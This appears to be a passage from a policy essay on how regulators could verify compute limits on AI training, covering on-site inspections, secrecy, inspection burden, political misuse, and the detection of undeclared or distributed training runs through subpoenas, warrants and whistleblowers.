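Proposals for on-site inspection borrow from arms control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors who would visit declared data centers, check that the total computing power was within the agreed limit and examine records of large training runs. It cites a treaty that allowed a limited number of tightly structured visits to count specific hardware, and the tamper-evident seals that nuclear inspectors put on material and check when they return. A compute inspector could similarly seal a drive containing a copy of the logs and leave it with the developer, who could then neither change the records undetected nor complain that the government had taken them.

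Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective for finding out where chips are, but invasive, labor-intensive and costly, so they would keep it for high-risk cases. Inspectors would collect the inventory and floor plan beforehand, then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and test that the equipment works. If 5% of the servers were dummies, a random sample of 60 servers would include at least one dummy about 95% of the time. Inspectors should also check who is showing them around. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

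During a visit, inspectors could confirm the number of chips, copy logs directly from the cluster's monitoring system, watch a timed rerun and ask the engineers on duty what the machines did last month. Engineers who never saw the declaration might mention the fine-tuning run without realizing it was missing from the declaration.

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for licensing frontier AI, treats underreported compute as perhaps the least worrying way to evade regulation. It argues that only a few data centers can train frontier models and that random or routine audits could catch illegal training. This argument seems right for a developer trying to hide a whole run in a large data center, but too optimistic for one that understates a known run by 13%, because knowing where the data center is does not help detect the understatement. The proposal also relied on the federal reporting duty,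 which has since ended.

#### Secrecy

A data center may hold model weights worth billions of dollars, customers' private data or classified government work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring AI chips rather than buildings, partly because governments would resist physical inspections of their most sensitive sites. A regulator checking compute needs only step counts and chip-hours, so it can limit the exposure by leaving the weights and code alone. A timed rerun is harder because the code has to run, even if the inspectors never read it. The developer could operate the cluster while the inspectors timed the run, but the inspectors would have to trust that the developer was running the original code.

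#### Burden

According to the same paper, there are hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centers, starting at about 5 megawatts, which is probably too many to inspect them all. The cluster in the example draws 56 megawatts, so a higher cutoff could still cover it while excluding many smaller sites. Inspectors could also visit only after a check of the paperwork had raised a question. An hour of lost time on the cluster would cost the developer little, but a week would cost about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour. The law should therefore limit how long an inspection can interrupt training.

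#### Political misuse

Pacific Legal Foundation warns that if the government can search a business at any time and for any reason, nothing prevents "harassment and political targeting". The FTC's dispute with Media Matters shows why an AI developer might worry about this, and an inspector inside a data center can do much more harm than a letter demanding documents. It would help to choose inspection targets at random from those above a published threshold and to require a judge's approval before each visit.

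The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally, whereas a rule based on judgments about risk would be easier for a hostile government to abuse. Amodei wants the government to follow a clearly defined process before it can block a model, so that its decisions aren't arbitrary. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Counting operations leaves less to dispute, but officials would still choose which close cases to pursue, and they could be lenient about a friendly developer's failed experiments.

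### The same cluster with no declaration

Now suppose the developer used the same 40,000 accelerators for 75 days and declared nothing. The regulator's best first tool would be special report orders sent to chip sellers, cloud providers and owners of large clusters rather than to developers. It could then compare each cluster's capacity with its known uses. A cluster of 40,000 chips can supply about 350 million chip-hours a year. If customers' bills account for 230 million and declared research for 48 million, 72 million are unexplained, which is as many as the training run used. That gap would justify a CID, but it wouldn't prove there was an undeclared run, because the chips might only have been idle.

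The regulator could use a CID to ask the cluster's owner what the chips did during those 75 days. An owner that had rented them out would have little reason to hide the customer's name. If the developer owned the cluster, the regulator would be asking the only party with a reason to lie, but an electricity bill showing a steady 56 megawatts would make it hard to claim the chips were switched off. The developer could still say it was serving customers, which the regulator could check against the developer's sales and internet traffic.

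A waiting period would never start, because the developer filed nothing. Penalties could still deter developers from failing to file, as they deter companies from failing to report a merger. An access order would work only after the regulator had identified the developer and opened an investigation, and a technical committee would come even later. An administrative warrant would be more useful here than in the declared case, because the regulator could select clusters by size and unexplained hours without knowing who had trained what.

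Prosecutors would need an insider or an incriminating document to get a criminal warrant. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A run this large would probably involve dozens of engineers, as well as data center staff and suppliers. An undeclared run should therefore be harder to keep secret than a cartel of three executives who meet in a hotel, provided the people involved know the run was supposed to be declared.

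The developer might also spread a large training run over many small sites instead of using one large cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers could do this, and recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting to detect such runs. Of the antitrust tools, demands for records from chip sellers and banks would then be more useful than a warrant for any single building, because the purchases and payments would still lead back to the same buyer unless it had used other companies to hide its identity.
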